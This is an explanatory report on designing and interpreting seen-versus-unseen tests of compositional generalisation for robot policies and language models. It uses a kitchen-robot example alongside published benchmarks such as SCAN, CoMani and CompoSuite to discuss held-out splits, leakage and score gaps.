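# Testing compositional generalisation with seen and unseen combinations in long tasks

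## What a seen-versus-unseen test is and what it is meant to show

A seen-versus-unseen test evaluates a trained AI system, such as a robot controller, on new combinations of things it encountered separately in training. The evaluators train the system on some combinations, hold out others, and compare how often it succeeds on each kind. Researchers use the comparison to study compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new arrangements of familiar parts. A person who has dried a blue mug and a red bowl, for example, can dry a red mug without being taught.

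### A kitchen robot as the example

As an invented example, a kitchen robot works with four objects (mug, bowl, plate, jug) in four colours (red, blue, green, yellow) and can perform six actions (rinse, dry, warm, weigh, put on the tray, put on the shelf). All fourteen items are components, the parts from which the evaluators build tasks. The six actions are also subgoals, intermediate results that the robot must reach to finish a task. A combination is a particular set or sequence of components that makes up one task. Each task applies three different subgoals, in order, to one coloured object. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of object and colour and 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 sequences of subgoals. This gives 16 × 120 = 1,920 possible tasks, such as "Rinse the red mug, weigh it, then put it on the shelf", which is far more than anyone would want to demonstrate by hand.

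These are long-horizon tasks, which involve completing several subgoals in a row, so an early error can spoil the later steps. For example, a robot that drops the mug at the sink cannot then weigh it.

The split divides the possible tasks into those used for training and those held out for testing. Suppose the evaluators hold out the red mug, the blue bowl, the green plate and the yellow jug, and record demonstrations with the other twelve pairs. Each object still appears in training in three colours, and each colour on three objects. The twelve pairs are seen combinations, and the four held-out pairs are unseen combinations because training included both components of each pair but not the pair itself. The evaluators train a policy, the model that chooses the robot's actions, on the demonstrations. A rollout is one attempt by the policy at one task from one starting state. The gap is the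 success rate on seen combinations minus the success rate on unseen ones, so a policy that succeeds in 90 of 100 rollouts with seen pairs and 60 of 100 with unseen pairs has a gap of 30 percentage points.

### Two explanations of a high training score

The policy succeeded 90 times out of 100 on the pairs it trained on, and it could have done so by lookup or by recombination. With lookup, the policy stores a motion for each combination during training and retrieves the one that matches the instruction. With recombination, it learns "red", "mug" and "rinse" as separate pieces and puts them together when the instruction calls for them. A large neural network has room for either method, even with all 120 sequences in the training data, where lookup needs 12 × 120 = 1,440 stored entries and recombination needs fourteen parts and a rule for chaining them.

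Success on seen tasks cannot show whether a policy recombines skills or replays stored motions, because both explanations predict it. Running more rollouts on those tasks only gives a more precise estimate of the success rate. Moving a mug a few centimetres does not help much either, because a stored motion that tolerates small changes in position would still succeed.

A lookup policy has no entry for the red mug. Its nearest entries are the blue mug and the red bowl, so it may fetch one of those or stall. A recombining policy should do about as well as it did on the combinations it has seen. Some policies fall between these two, and they cause much of the trouble in practice. For example, a policy might store chunks larger than a component but smaller than a task, such as "rinse then dry" as one fluid movement, and join them end to end.

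### Where the design came from

The argument behind the test dates from 1988, when the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and argued that a mind with this property must have structured internal representations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) traces how later researchers turned this claim about representations into tests of behaviour.

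*Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known of those tests. The network must translate commands from a 13-word language into action sequences, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the 20,910 possible commands, the best got 99.8% of the rest right. They also trained networks on a set that included "jump" only as a bare command, alongside every composed command for the other verbs, and tested them on composed commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". The network with the best overall record got more than 99.5% of the training commands right but only 0.08% of the test commands. The best of all 180 designs got 1.2% of the test commands right.

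Tests with held-out pairs appeared at about the same time in visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about pictures. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2016) used rendered scenes in which every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan, then swapped the two palettes for testing. On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, the strongest model's accuracy fell from 85% to 51%. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to an agent exploring a 3D room. The researchers trained a question-answering module to read the agent's internal state. Its training questions included the blue car and the green table but never paired "blue" with "table". Accuracy on the held-out pairs was well above chance and somewhat below training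 accuracy.

Some methods now solve SCAN almost completely. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes solving it with a handful of worked examples in the prompt, some showing how to break a long command into short ones and others chosen to cover the meaning of the whole command language. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% for a purpose-built model trained on randomly generated grammars. But models trained in the ordinary way on SCAN's own examples can still fail on unseen commands. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on SCAN and got 12% to 23% on commands whose action sequences were longer than any in training. Performance therefore depends heavily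 on how a system learned the parts it combines, so a test result should be attributed to a policy together with its training data.

### The inference and its premises

Written out in full, the usual argument from a large gap runs like this. The policy succeeds often on seen combinations and much less often on unseen ones. Moreover:

1. every component of the unseen combinations is known to the policy, and so is the rule for joining them;
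2. the unseen combinations are truly new, with no equivalent in the training data;
3. the seen and unseen test sets would be equally hard for a policy that had trained on both.

Therefore the policy's success on seen combinations depends on having been trained on those particular combinations. This conclusion requires all of the numbered premises.

Fu and Liu state the first two as conditions on sets: the combinations in training and test must not overlap, and every part and every joining rule in the test must also occur in training. These conditions are surprisingly hard to satisfy. In *C-VQA*, Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017) re-divided a large set of human questions about photographs so that no question-answer pair fell on both sides. They tried to cover the test concepts in training, but only 73.5% of the distinct concepts appeared there. Coverage was 98.8% when weighted by how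 often each concept occurs, so the gap is small in that dataset, but in a robot benchmark with a few dozen test tasks, one missing concept could affect a noticeable share of the test.

Researchers can disagree about what counts as a component. In SCAN's length split, networks train on commands that need up to 22 actions and are tested on longer ones. Lake and Baroni consider this fair because training shows every word in use. But *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the test commands contain a pattern of the form "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions, so it never occurs in training. The low scores suggest a failure to recombine if "around" and "thrice" are the components, but if the whole pattern is a component, the networks never had a chance to learn it.

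A model can also know a component to a greater or lesser degree. In Lake and Baroni's experiment, the bare command "jump" made up about 10% of training presentations, so the networks saw it often, but in only one context. When 8 composed "jump" commands were added to training, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%; with 16 it was 77.8% and with 32 it was 88.4%. In the kitchen, a jug that appears only in green is also only partly known, because the data don't show whether its shape or its colour identifies it. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) therefore want the parts not just to be present in training but to be about equally frequent in training and test, while the combinations differ as much as possible. Distribution-based splits are built on this idea.

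A combination meant to be new may already occur in the training data without anyone noticing. Lake and Baroni ran the "jump" experiment again with "turn left" as the isolated command, and the best network scored 90.3%. They explain that the action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had already practised it in many combinations. Similarly, a robot's kitchen demonstrations might repeatedly show it pushing the red mug aside to reach the bowl. The policy would then have handled a red mug dozens of times, even though no instruction mentions one.

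Equal hardness is easiest to see as a subtraction. Let *S* be success on seen combinations, *U* success on unseen ones, and *U\** the success that the same kind of policy would reach on the held-out combinations if training had included them. Then

*S* − *U* = (*S* − *U\**) + (*U\** − *U*).

Only the second bracket measures the effect of newness, because the first reflects a difference in difficulty. If the yellow jug is simply awkward to grip and *U\** is 80%, then 10 points of the kitchen robot's 30-point gap come from the jug's difficulty. CLEVR partly checks for such differences. Spheres came in all eight colours in both conditions, and all models did about equally well on the colour of spheres before and after the swap, so it is unlikely that the swapped pictures were harder in general. C-VQA is less able to separate newness from other causes. For the question "what sport", the most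 common answer was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test, so a model that relied on common answers would lose accuracy whether or not it could recombine. The drops that Agrawal and colleagues report, such as 55.9% to 45.3% for one attention-based model, also compare two separately trained copies of each model, one for the original division of the data and one for the new.

### Four ways the scores can come out

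A model that recombines learned parts should score high on both seen and unseen combinations, say 90% and 88%. A model that stores large chunks would also do so if the held-out tasks happen to consist of those chunks. This probably explains part of the high score on SCAN's random split, where the two halves of a new test command typically occur many times in training, each joined to something else. Individual errors can help show whether a model has learned the rule. The network that did so well on "turn left" got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong, and it is hard to imagine a person who had grasped the rule doing that.

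A high seen score and a low unseen score, as with "jump", are usually taken to mean that the system is looking up stored combinations, which is a fair reading if the premises hold. But Vegner and colleagues note that a system may have recombinable representations and still fail because of another module. In a robot, that module might be the gripper control. Showing that a policy replays stored sequences requires further evidence from its rollouts. Most real gaps are also partial, like CLEVR's fall to 51%.

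Low scores on both seen and unseen combinations give almost no evidence about recombination. Lake and Baroni's simplest networks got less than 1.5% on the random split, and did equally badly on their own training commands. The gap between seen and unseen scores can never exceed the seen score, so theirs was near zero. Long-horizon tasks run into this problem quickly. If a robot manages each subgoal 70% of the time and the subgoals are independent, it finishes a three-subgoal task only 34% of the time (0.7³), so the gap can be at most 34 points.

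The unseen score is sometimes higher. Novelty should not help a policy, so the likely causes are an easier held-out set or chance. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text version of simulated household chores, and their best agent scored 82.6% on the seen set and 84.1% on the unseen set. They also report results for models they had not trained on the benchmark, for which neither set was "seen" in any useful sense. One of these scored 38.6% on seen tasks (54 of 140) and 45.5% on unseen tasks (61 of 134). Another, GPT-4o, scored higher on seen tasks, with 36.4% against 32.1%. Gaps of four to seven points therefore occur without any training, so a difference of 1.5 points needs no special explanation.

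### Other things that "unseen" can mean

ALFWorld's unseen set tests agents in new rooms, but not necessarily on new combinations. ALFWorld is based on ALFRED, a benchmark of household instructions in 120 simulated rooms, whose demonstrations average 50 steps. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) defines unseen by room, with unseen test tasks in 8 rooms that are absent from training and seen ones in 107 rooms that are present. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) keeps this definition and states that an unseen task may involve a familiar pairing of object and destination, so putting an apple in a fridge can count as unseen because the kitchen is new. *AtomTree* (2026) still uses the room-based definition. *NeSyPr* (2025) instead divides ALFWorld's tasks afresh and reserves "unseen" for entirely new tasks, while its seen tasks share their goals with training but change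 where the objects are. Results reported as "ALFWorld unseen" can therefore measure different abilities in different papers.

Other studies hold out object instances or whole categories. For the kitchen robot, a new instance would be a red mug with a different handle, and a new category would be a kettle if training never included one. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish their setting from work on questions about objects absent from training, such as asking whether the dog is black and white when no dog appeared in training. A policy's failure on the kettle is not a failure to recombine known parts, because the policy never learned about kettles. A failure in a new room is harder to interpret, because the walls, lighting, layout and object pairings may all have changed at once.

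## Choosing which kind of new combination to test

Evaluators who plan a seen-versus-unseen test must first decide what should be new about the unseen tasks. The five common choices are a new pair of attribute and object, a new pair of object and destination, a new set of subgoals, a new order of known subgoals, and a longer chain than any in training. These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest, but the ranking depends on the policy and its training data, and some published results reverse it.

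### A new attribute on a known object

The kitchen split, with its held-out red mug, tests new pairs of attribute and object. VIMA, a 2023 benchmark in which a simulated robot follows prompts that mix words and images, also tests such pairs. *GraphPoint* (Luo and Wang, 2026) reports that VIMA has four levels of generalisation, and that its combinatorial level combines objects and textures that appeared separately in training.

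Success on a new pairing of colour and object shows that the policy can find an object from a description it has not seen as a whole. The motion hardly changes, since a robot grips a red mug much as it grips a blue one, so the test mostly measures how well the policy interprets the instruction and the image. It doesn't test whether the policy can join subgoals.

The scene also needs rival objects. If the red mug is the only mug on the counter, a policy that ignores colour words will still fetch it. In *MANIPSCOPE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this by replaying the same starting scene once for each candidate object and changing only the instruction. Ten policies followed every instruction on 3.9% of 1,000 scenes, compared with the 16% expected from a chooser that never read the instruction. An agent built on GPT-6 reached 88%, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

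### A new destination for a known object

Suppose the kitchen robot has put bowls on the shelf and mugs on the tray, but never a mug on the shelf. Both the instruction to put a mug on the shelf and the movement it requires are then new.

CoMani, the benchmark that Luo and Wang built to test their policy GraphPoint, has a careful version of this in its first suite, which combines three objects (a bowl, cream cheese and a wine bottle) with six destinations (on, or to the right of, a plate, a stove and a cabinet). Training includes 12 of the 18 resulting tasks. Each held-out task keeps an object and a landmark that were paired in training but changes the relation between them. For example, training includes "Put the bowl to the right of the plate" and the test includes "Put the bowl on the plate". Training also includes putting the cream cheese and the wine bottle on the plate, so any two of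 "bowl", "on" and "plate" have occurred together in training, and only the combination of all three is new.

Luo and Wang also matched the starting scenes wherever they could, so that the same arrangement of objects appears with different instructions. A policy that acts on the image alone will then do the same thing under each instruction and must fail at least one of them.

The evaluation used 30 rollouts per task. π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions), scored 91.1% on seen tasks and 48.3% on unseen ones. GraphPoint scored 96.4% and 80.0%. π0.5's results varied widely across the six held-out tasks, with at least 80% on three, 33.3% on another and 6.7% on the other two. With so few held-out tasks, choosing different ones could have produced a very different gap between seen and unseen scores.

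CoMani's second suite keeps the relation "to the right" and varies the action between putting, sweeping and rotating. A rollout counts as a success only if the robot uses the named action, so pushing the bowl to the right place fails when the instruction was to put it there. GraphPoint has the best average on unseen combinations, 68.9%, against 60.0% for DP3, a policy that works from 3D points. But the three held-out tasks test two kinds of novelty. Two of them swap putting and sweeping on a familiar pair of object and landmark, and on these DP3 averaged 90% and GraphPoint 65%. The third is to rotate the cream cheese, when the only thing the robot rotated in training was a stove knob. GraphPoint succeeded at this 76.7% of the time, and the other policies never did. GraphPoint's lead therefore comes entirely from this one task, whose action appeared in a single context in training, like "jump"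 in Lake and Baroni's experiment. Evaluators who mix kinds of novelty in one test should report a separate score for each.

### A new set of subgoals

The kitchen robot's six subgoals, taken three at a time, give 20 sets, and each set has 6 possible orders, which makes the 120 sequences. To test a new set, the evaluators would hold out all 6 orders of "rinse, weigh, put on the shelf" from training. A policy that succeeds can complete those three subgoals without having seen them together. It may still rely on stored chunks such as "rinse, then weigh", which remains in training with different third subgoals.

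A grid of start and goal states is a compact way to build such a test. For *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) made four simulated scenes, each with N start states and N goal states, giving N × N possible tasks. They recorded 300 demonstrations for each of N start-goal pairs, then tested on those pairs and all the remaining ones. Over the four scenes there are 18 seen tasks and 82 unseen ones. In one scene the robot has to fetch a brush and draw with it, and the start state determines where the brush is. An unseen pair can require the beginning of one demonstration and the end of another, which is possible only if the demonstrations together cover every part of the route.

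This design covers very few of the possible combinations. If N pairs include all N starts and all N goals, each start occurs with only one goal. During training, a policy can then predict the whole task from the starting image and learn to ignore the goal. The kitchen split covers more combinations, since each object appears in three colours.

One standard policy, which receives a picture of the goal, fell from 96% on seen pairs to 42% on unseen pairs in the scene with the highest scores, and from 47% to 12% in the scene that Zhang and colleagues describe as the most challenging. Their planner, which learned from short clips of the demonstrations and joined clips together at test time, scored 97% on seen pairs and 96% on unseen pairs in the first scene, and 50% on both in the second.

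The planner scores 59% overall on seen pairs and 54% on unseen ones, although the gap within each scene is at most one point. The reported totals and averages are consistent with grids of N = 2, 4, 4 and 8. If those are the sizes, the hardest scene supplies 8 of the 18 seen tasks but 56 of the 82 unseen ones, which lowers the unseen average. Larger grids always have a larger share of unseen pairs, so evaluators should compare seen and unseen scores within each scene before averaging.

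### A new order of known subgoals

One kind of new combination puts subgoals that were seen together in training into a new order. For example, the training data contain "rinse, weigh, put on the shelf" and the test is "weigh, rinse, put on the shelf". Success shows that the policy takes the order from the instruction and that each skill still works when a different one comes before it. It does not show that the policy could handle a set of subgoals it has never seen together.

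Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LiLo-VLA*, tested new step orders in nine simulated scenes. Six have tasks of three or four steps, each with one trained order and one new order. In one of them, the robot learned to turn on the stove, pick up a coffee pot and place it on the stove, and was tested on placing the pot before turning on the stove. After fine-tuning on continuous demonstrations in the original order, π0.5 succeeded in 83% of rollouts with that order and 0% with the new one. Yang and colleagues observed that it frequently ignored the changed instruction and carried on in the trained order.

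This is strong evidence of replay. However, a rollout counted only if the robot performed every skill in the exact order, so a robot that performed every skill in the old order also scored zero. The result shows that π0.5 did not follow the new order, but not that it was unable to perform the skills in that order.

The policy also had little need to attend to order during training. Yang and colleagues estimate that the number of valid orders for picking and placing *M* independent objects can grow like (2*M*)!/2^*M*, which is about 80 billion for eight objects. A robot with one gripper must put down one object before it picks up the next, so it has only *M*! possible orders, or 40,320 for eight objects and 2 for two objects. The training demonstrations for the two-object scenes used only one of the two orders, so they never showed that the order could vary.

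LiLo-VLA, their own system, scored 78% on the original orders and 85% on the new ones. It receives the order as a ready-made plan, and a conventional motion planner moves the arm to each object before the learned policy takes over. In simulation, an oracle (a stand-in for one part of the system) also gave it the correct positions of objects. The result shows that learned skills can work in a new order when other software manages the sequence, but not whether the learned policy itself could follow a new order.

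### A longer chain than any in training

A kitchen robot trained on sequences of three subgoals could be tested on sequences of four, of which there are 360. To succeed, it has to keep track of its progress and stop at the right moment, after more subgoals than it ever completed in training. Even a policy that recombines subgoals perfectly should succeed less often on longer sequences. If it has an independent 90% chance of completing each subgoal, its success rate falls from 73% for three subgoals to 59% for five.

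*HeLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains on a real robot arm. One model keeps written notes of what the robot has done and issues commands, which a second model carries out. In one task, training included up to three presses of a button and the test required more, such as five. In another, the robot trained on pressing three coloured buttons in a given order and was tested on longer sequences, such as red, green, blue, green, blue, red. It completed 100% of the required subgoals on the unseen counts and 95% on the longer sequences.

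These scores count completed subgoals and ignore both order and stopping. A rival system that stored pictures instead of notes also scored 100% on the unseen counts, although it failed to stop, which is a serious failure when the task is to press a button five times. The overall figure of 78% averages five different tests, one of which does not test recombination because the robot has to find an object that never appeared in training.

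### Separating new combinations from length

A benchmark can grade length and novelty separately. Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA-Bench*, did this for agents that plan the work of one to three simulated robots by calling ready-made skills such as "take" and "put". Their tasks fall into 12 scenario families, such as doing laundry or making coffee, and into three regimes of novelty:

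- In-domain tasks have a structure that occurs in training for the same family, with new objects, goals and starting arrangements.
- Compositional tasks combine mechanisms that training never combined in that family. For example, a rule about where to store things may have occurred in training only in another family.
- Held-out tasks belong to a packaging family that is entirely absent from training.

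Bernat and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and it succeeded in 38.2% of in-domain episodes, 33.3% of compositional ones and 24.0% of held-out ones. The scores fall in the expected order, but the 95% intervals of the first two overlap (35.1–41.4% and 27.1–40.2%). The in-domain tasks come from eleven scenario families, the compositional tasks from seven of those, and the held-out tasks from one, so part of each drop could come from the mix of scenarios.

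Bernat and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of successful skill calls in an expert's solution, and sort the tasks into five bands.

| Band | Skill calls needed | Success of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10–15 | 72.7% |
| Medium | 16–30 | 39.3% |
| Long | 31–45 | 32.4% |
| Very long | 46–65 | 30.0% |
| Extreme | 66–90 | 21.9% |

The bands sort tasks only by length, so a long task may be no longer than the training tasks. The program that generated the training data kept adding requests until a task needed more than 40 decisions, so the model had practised on long tasks. Its success still fell by almost half between the short and medium bands. A decline with length is therefore poor evidence that a model fails on unfamiliar lengths, unless the evaluators know how long the training tasks were.

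### Training on single skills or on whole tasks

Evaluators must also decide whether to train only on atomic tasks, which have a single subgoal, or to include some longer tasks as well. With only atomic tasks in training, every long task is unseen, so evaluators can't measure how much the score drops from seen to unseen long tasks. The test instead measures whether the policy can join skills at all.

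In CoMani's third suite, Luo and Wang trained policies on single placements and tested them on six sequences of three placements. One sequence was to put the wine bottle on the stove, the cream cheese to the right of the plate and the bowl on the cabinet. π0.5 scored 100%, 96.7% and 100% on these tasks separately, so it would complete the sequence about 97% of the time if the subgoals were independent. In 20 rollouts of the sequence, it completed the first step every time but never completed the second. The simulator signalled the end of each step, so the policy cannot have failed by missing the moment to move on. A likely cause is that the second skill had to begin from wherever the first one left the arm and the objects, and no demonstration began there.

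GraphPoint completed this sequence in 80% of rollouts under the same conditions. It did much worse when a held-out placement came in the middle of the sequence. It put the bowl to the right of the stove in 83.3% of rollouts when that was the whole task, but when that was the second step, it completed the first two steps in only 10% of rollouts. Success on a task by itself can therefore be a poor predictor of success on the same step within a longer sequence.

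Yang and colleagues also tried atomic training, for tasks of 9 to 16 steps. They gave π0.5 the instructions one at a time, and it scored 0% on every order, including the one they call original. No order was in its training data, so these scores give no information about new orders.

Training on some whole tasks gives the policy practice at moving from one skill to the next, and gives evaluators a score on seen combinations to compare with the score on unseen ones. But the policy can memorise whole sequences, as π0.5 seems to have done in the coffee-pot scenes.

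*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) varied the training mixture directly, using puzzles on coloured grids. A model receives a grid of shapes and a list of transformations, such as "move up, then rotate", and must produce the resulting grid. The table gives the scores of the model that did best on seen tasks at the first two levels.

| Level | Training | Test | Seen | Unseen |
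|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Single transformations and some pairs | New pairs | 81.0% | 0.1% |
| C2 | Some pairs only | New pairs | 79.0% | 0.1% |
| C3 | Single transformations and pairs | Chains of three | 82.0% | 7.2% |

Adding single transformations to the training data made no visible difference between C1 and C2, but both unseen scores were near zero, so a small benefit could not have shown up. The model did slightly better on longer chains than on new pairs, the opposite of the usual ranking. All the models compared in the table were small and trained from scratch, so their scores are weak evidence about large pretrained policies.

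### From the claim to the held-out tasks

The table below starts from the claim that the evaluators want to make.

| Claim about the policy | What to hold out | What training should contain | Published design |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can find an object from a new description | Pairs of attribute and object | Each attribute on several objects, and each object with several attributes | VIMA's combinatorial level |
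| It can take a known object to a place that is new for that object | Pairs of object and destination | The object at other destinations, and other objects at that destination | CoMani's first suite (Luo and Wang) |
| It can combine subgoals that no demonstration combined | Whole sets of subgoals, in every order | Each subgoal in several other sets | Start-goal grid (Zhang and colleagues) |
| It follows the order in the instruction | Some orders of a set | Other sets in more than one order | Reordered tasks in LiLo-VLA (Yang and colleagues) |
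| It can keep track of longer tasks | Every chain above a chosen length | Chains of several shorter lengths | Longer sequences in HeLM (Kim and colleagues); C3 in COGITAO (Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues) |
| It can join skills that it learned separately | Every task with more than one subgoal | Atomic tasks only | CoMani's third suite (Luo and Wang) |
| It can take on a new type of job with known skills | A whole task family | Other families that use similar skills | Packaging tasks in MAGMA-Bench (Bernat and colleagues) |

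## Building the held-out split

Once evaluators know what kind of combination should be new, they have to decide exactly which combinations stay out of training. They can do this in five steps:

1. List the components, and keep only those that change what the policy should do.
2. Write out the grid of all combinations.
3. Hold out some cells of the grid, so that every component still appears in training with several different partners.
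4. Search the training data for the held-out combinations, including inside longer tasks and under other names.
5. Record how close each test task is to the nearest training task.

CompoSuite, a benchmark of simulated robot arms, illustrates the first two steps. According to *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025), each CompoSuite task combines a robot arm, an object, an obstacle and an objective, with four options for each. The obstacles are a wall in front of the object, a doorway near it, a wall in front of the goal, or nothing. The objectives are to pick and place the object, push it, put it on a shelf or drop it in a trash can. The full grid has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 tasks.

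CompoSuite also tested whether each component matters by giving trained agents a task description with one wrong component. Success fell substantially when the arm, the object or the objective was wrong, but much less when the obstacle was wrong, probably because the agents had learned movements that clear several obstacles. For such an agent, a familiar object behind an unfamiliar obstacle is hardly a new task, so success on it is weak evidence of recombination.

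### Holding out the diagonal

The kitchen robot's objects and colours make a grid of 16 cells. The split from the beginning of this report holds out the diagonal:

| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | held out | training | training | training |
| Bowl | training | held out | training | training |
| Plate | training | training | held out | training |
| Jug | training | training | training | held out |

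The split holds out one cell from each row and each column. Each cell contains 120 tasks, one for each sequence of subgoals, so 480 of the 1,920 tasks are unseen.

The choice of these four cells is arbitrary. Shifting the diagonal one column to the right, wrapping round at the edge, gives another split with the same properties. The original and three such shifts together hold out every cell exactly once. This takes four training runs, because a policy trained on the red mug can't be tested on it as an unseen combination, but the average result no longer depends on which four cells the evaluators chose. That matters a lot when scores vary as much between held-out tasks as π0.5's did in CoMani. Drawing one split at random would need only one training run.

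The evaluators could also hold out two diagonals, which leaves two colours for each object in training, or three, which leaves one. Holding out more cells provides more unseen tasks to test, but gives the policy less chance to learn each component separately from the ones it is paired with.

### A component with only one partner

Suppose the evaluators again hold out four cells, this time the red, blue and yellow jugs and the red mug. All four objects and all four colours still appear in training, so the split passes a simple coverage check. But the policy now trains on jugs only in green, so it may fail to recognise one in another colour. Three of the four test cells are jugs, so if the policy fails on all of them and always succeeds with the red mug, its unseen score is 25%, which looks like a general failure to recombine.

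*Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides fixed task lists for the CompoSuite benchmark, so that different research groups can use the same split. The ordinary list has 224 training tasks and 32 test tasks. The restricted list has 56 training tasks, only one of which uses the IIWA arm, and holds out the other 63 IIWA tasks. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) uses a milder split of the same 256 tasks. It holds out all 16 tasks that pair the Panda arm with the wall in front of the object, and trains on the other 240, in which the arm and the wall each still occur 48 times.

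The benchmark's baseline results differ greatly between splits. One baseline agent uses a single network for all tasks, and the other is modular, with a separate small network for each arm, object, obstacle and objective.

| Training tasks | Single network, unseen tasks | Modular agent, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 224, drawn uniformly | 41% | 88% |
| 56, drawn uniformly | 18% | 8% |
| 56, only one of them pick-and-place | 9% | 1% |

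The ranking of the two agents reverses between the first and second rows, so a comparison made on one split may not hold on another. The agents trained on 56 tasks succeeded only slightly more than 40% of the time on their own training tasks, so part of the drop comes from poorly learned skills. In the last row, the unseen tasks are all pick-and-place. The single network succeeded on 30% of those that used the same arm as its one pick-and-place training task and on 3% of the others, so very little of what it had learned with that arm transferred.

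### Which component a policy relies on

When two components always occur together in training, a policy can rely on either one. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, tested which one robot policies rely on. Their instructions for a simulated tabletop robot combine six verbs, six sizes, six colours, six objects and five positions, which makes 6,480 instructions. One is to grasp the smallest red cube on the left of the table. For each pair of factors, they trained policies only on the diagonal, the reverse of the kitchen split. In the colour-and-object experiment, for example, every red object was a cube and every yellow object was a sphere.

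They then gave the policies instructions from outside the diagonal. To compare colour with object, they put a blue star and a red cup on the table and told the robot to grasp the blue cup, which was not there. A robot that reaches for the star has followed the colour, and one that reaches for the cup has followed the object. From *N*₁ rollouts that follow the first factor and *N*₂ that follow the second, they calculate the factor dominance rate:

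(*N*₁ − *N*₂) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂)

The rate is 0% if the policy follows both factors equally often and 100% if it always follows the first. Six pretrained policies were trained on 300 demonstrations per pair of factors, and each result comes from 400 rollouts.

Colour dominated object in all six policies. π0.5 had the highest rate, 57.3%, meaning that about 79% of its rollouts that followed either colour or object followed colour. The others ranged from 17.5% to 42.1%. Colour also dominated size, at 31% to 56%. The general ranking was colour, object, position, verb, size, though OpenVLA-oft relied on position least. The small differences are less reliable. A language model classified the rollout videos, and it agreed with human annotators on 88.7% of a sample of 80. When Qi and colleagues raised the margin that counts as a win from 5% to 10%, several neighbouring ranks became ties.

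Some components need to appear in more combinations during training than others. A policy that has only seen green jugs is likely to rely on their colour. Policies can also easily neglect verbs and sizes, so a test of new verb-object pairs needs training data that pairs the same object with several verbs.

Qi and colleagues also showed that the pattern of training cells matters when the number of demonstrations stays the same. On a real robot, they used 4 × 4 grids, one of which combined four bun colours with four positions. With 100 demonstrations, training on an L-shaped pattern (one full row and one full column) led to success in 11 of 48 rollouts, and training on random cells led to 18 successes. A third pattern, made up of the diagonal, the cells next to it, and a full column that fixes the more neglected factor while varying the other, led to 26. The L shape leaves most components with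 a single partner, like the green jug. The rollouts covered all 16 cells, trained and untrained, so these scores don't measure success on unseen combinations alone.

In the same experiment, the third pattern also beat training on all 16 cells, which left only about six demonstrations per cell. Training on the complete grid with the same total number of demonstrations therefore does not always give an upper bound on performance.

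### Leaks through longer tasks and other names

A held-out combination can enter the training data in ways that a text search for "red mug" would miss, such as inside a longer task. Suppose evaluators hold out "rinse, weigh, put on the shelf" in every order, but also train on sequences of four subgoals. Of the 360 possible sequences, 72 contain all three held-out subgoals, and in 36 of those the three are consecutive. A policy that stores chunks could copy the three consecutive subgoals from a longer demonstration. The strict rule is to remove all 72 sequences from training. A looser rule removes only the 36 in which the subgoals are consecutive, so the policy still gets some help from the other 36. Evaluators should state which rule they used.

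Held-out combinations can also enter the training data as paraphrases, especially if several people wrote the instructions. "Clean the crimson cup" may be the held-out task "rinse the red mug" in other words. Converting each demonstration into a list of component codes, such as RINSE-RED-MUG, and searching the codes is safer than searching the instructions. In simulation, a log of every object the gripper touched also shows when the robot pushed the red mug aside while reaching for something else.

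Keysers and colleagues used a similar method for one of their SCAN splits. They treated commands as the same pattern if they differed only in the verb or in a swap such as "left" for "right" or "twice" for "thrice", and put all commands with the same pattern on the same side of the split.

The third route is tuning. Evaluators usually adjust settings such as the learning rate until the policy does well on a validation set. If that set comes from the held-out cells, the settings carry information about them. Keysers and colleagues therefore recommend tuning on a random split, or on a random part of the training set, when the aim is to measure how a model performs on an unfamiliar distribution.

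### Counting shared components

Two unseen tasks can lie at very different distances from the training data. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, turned this into a ladder of difficulty. For each test example, they find the training example that shares the most components with it. Their compositional similarity index, *c*, is the smallest number of shared components that the split allows. For a kitchen task made of one action, one colour and one object, such as "warm the red mug", the levels are:

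| Level | What training contains |
|---|---|
| *c* = 3 | "Warm the red mug" itself, so nothing is new |
| *c* = 2 | Every two of the components together, as in "warm the red bowl", "warm the blue mug" and "rinse the red mug", but never all three |
| *c* = 1 | Each component, but no two of them together, as in "warm the blue bowl", "dry the red plate" and "rinse the green mug" |
| *c* = 0 | Some components not at all |

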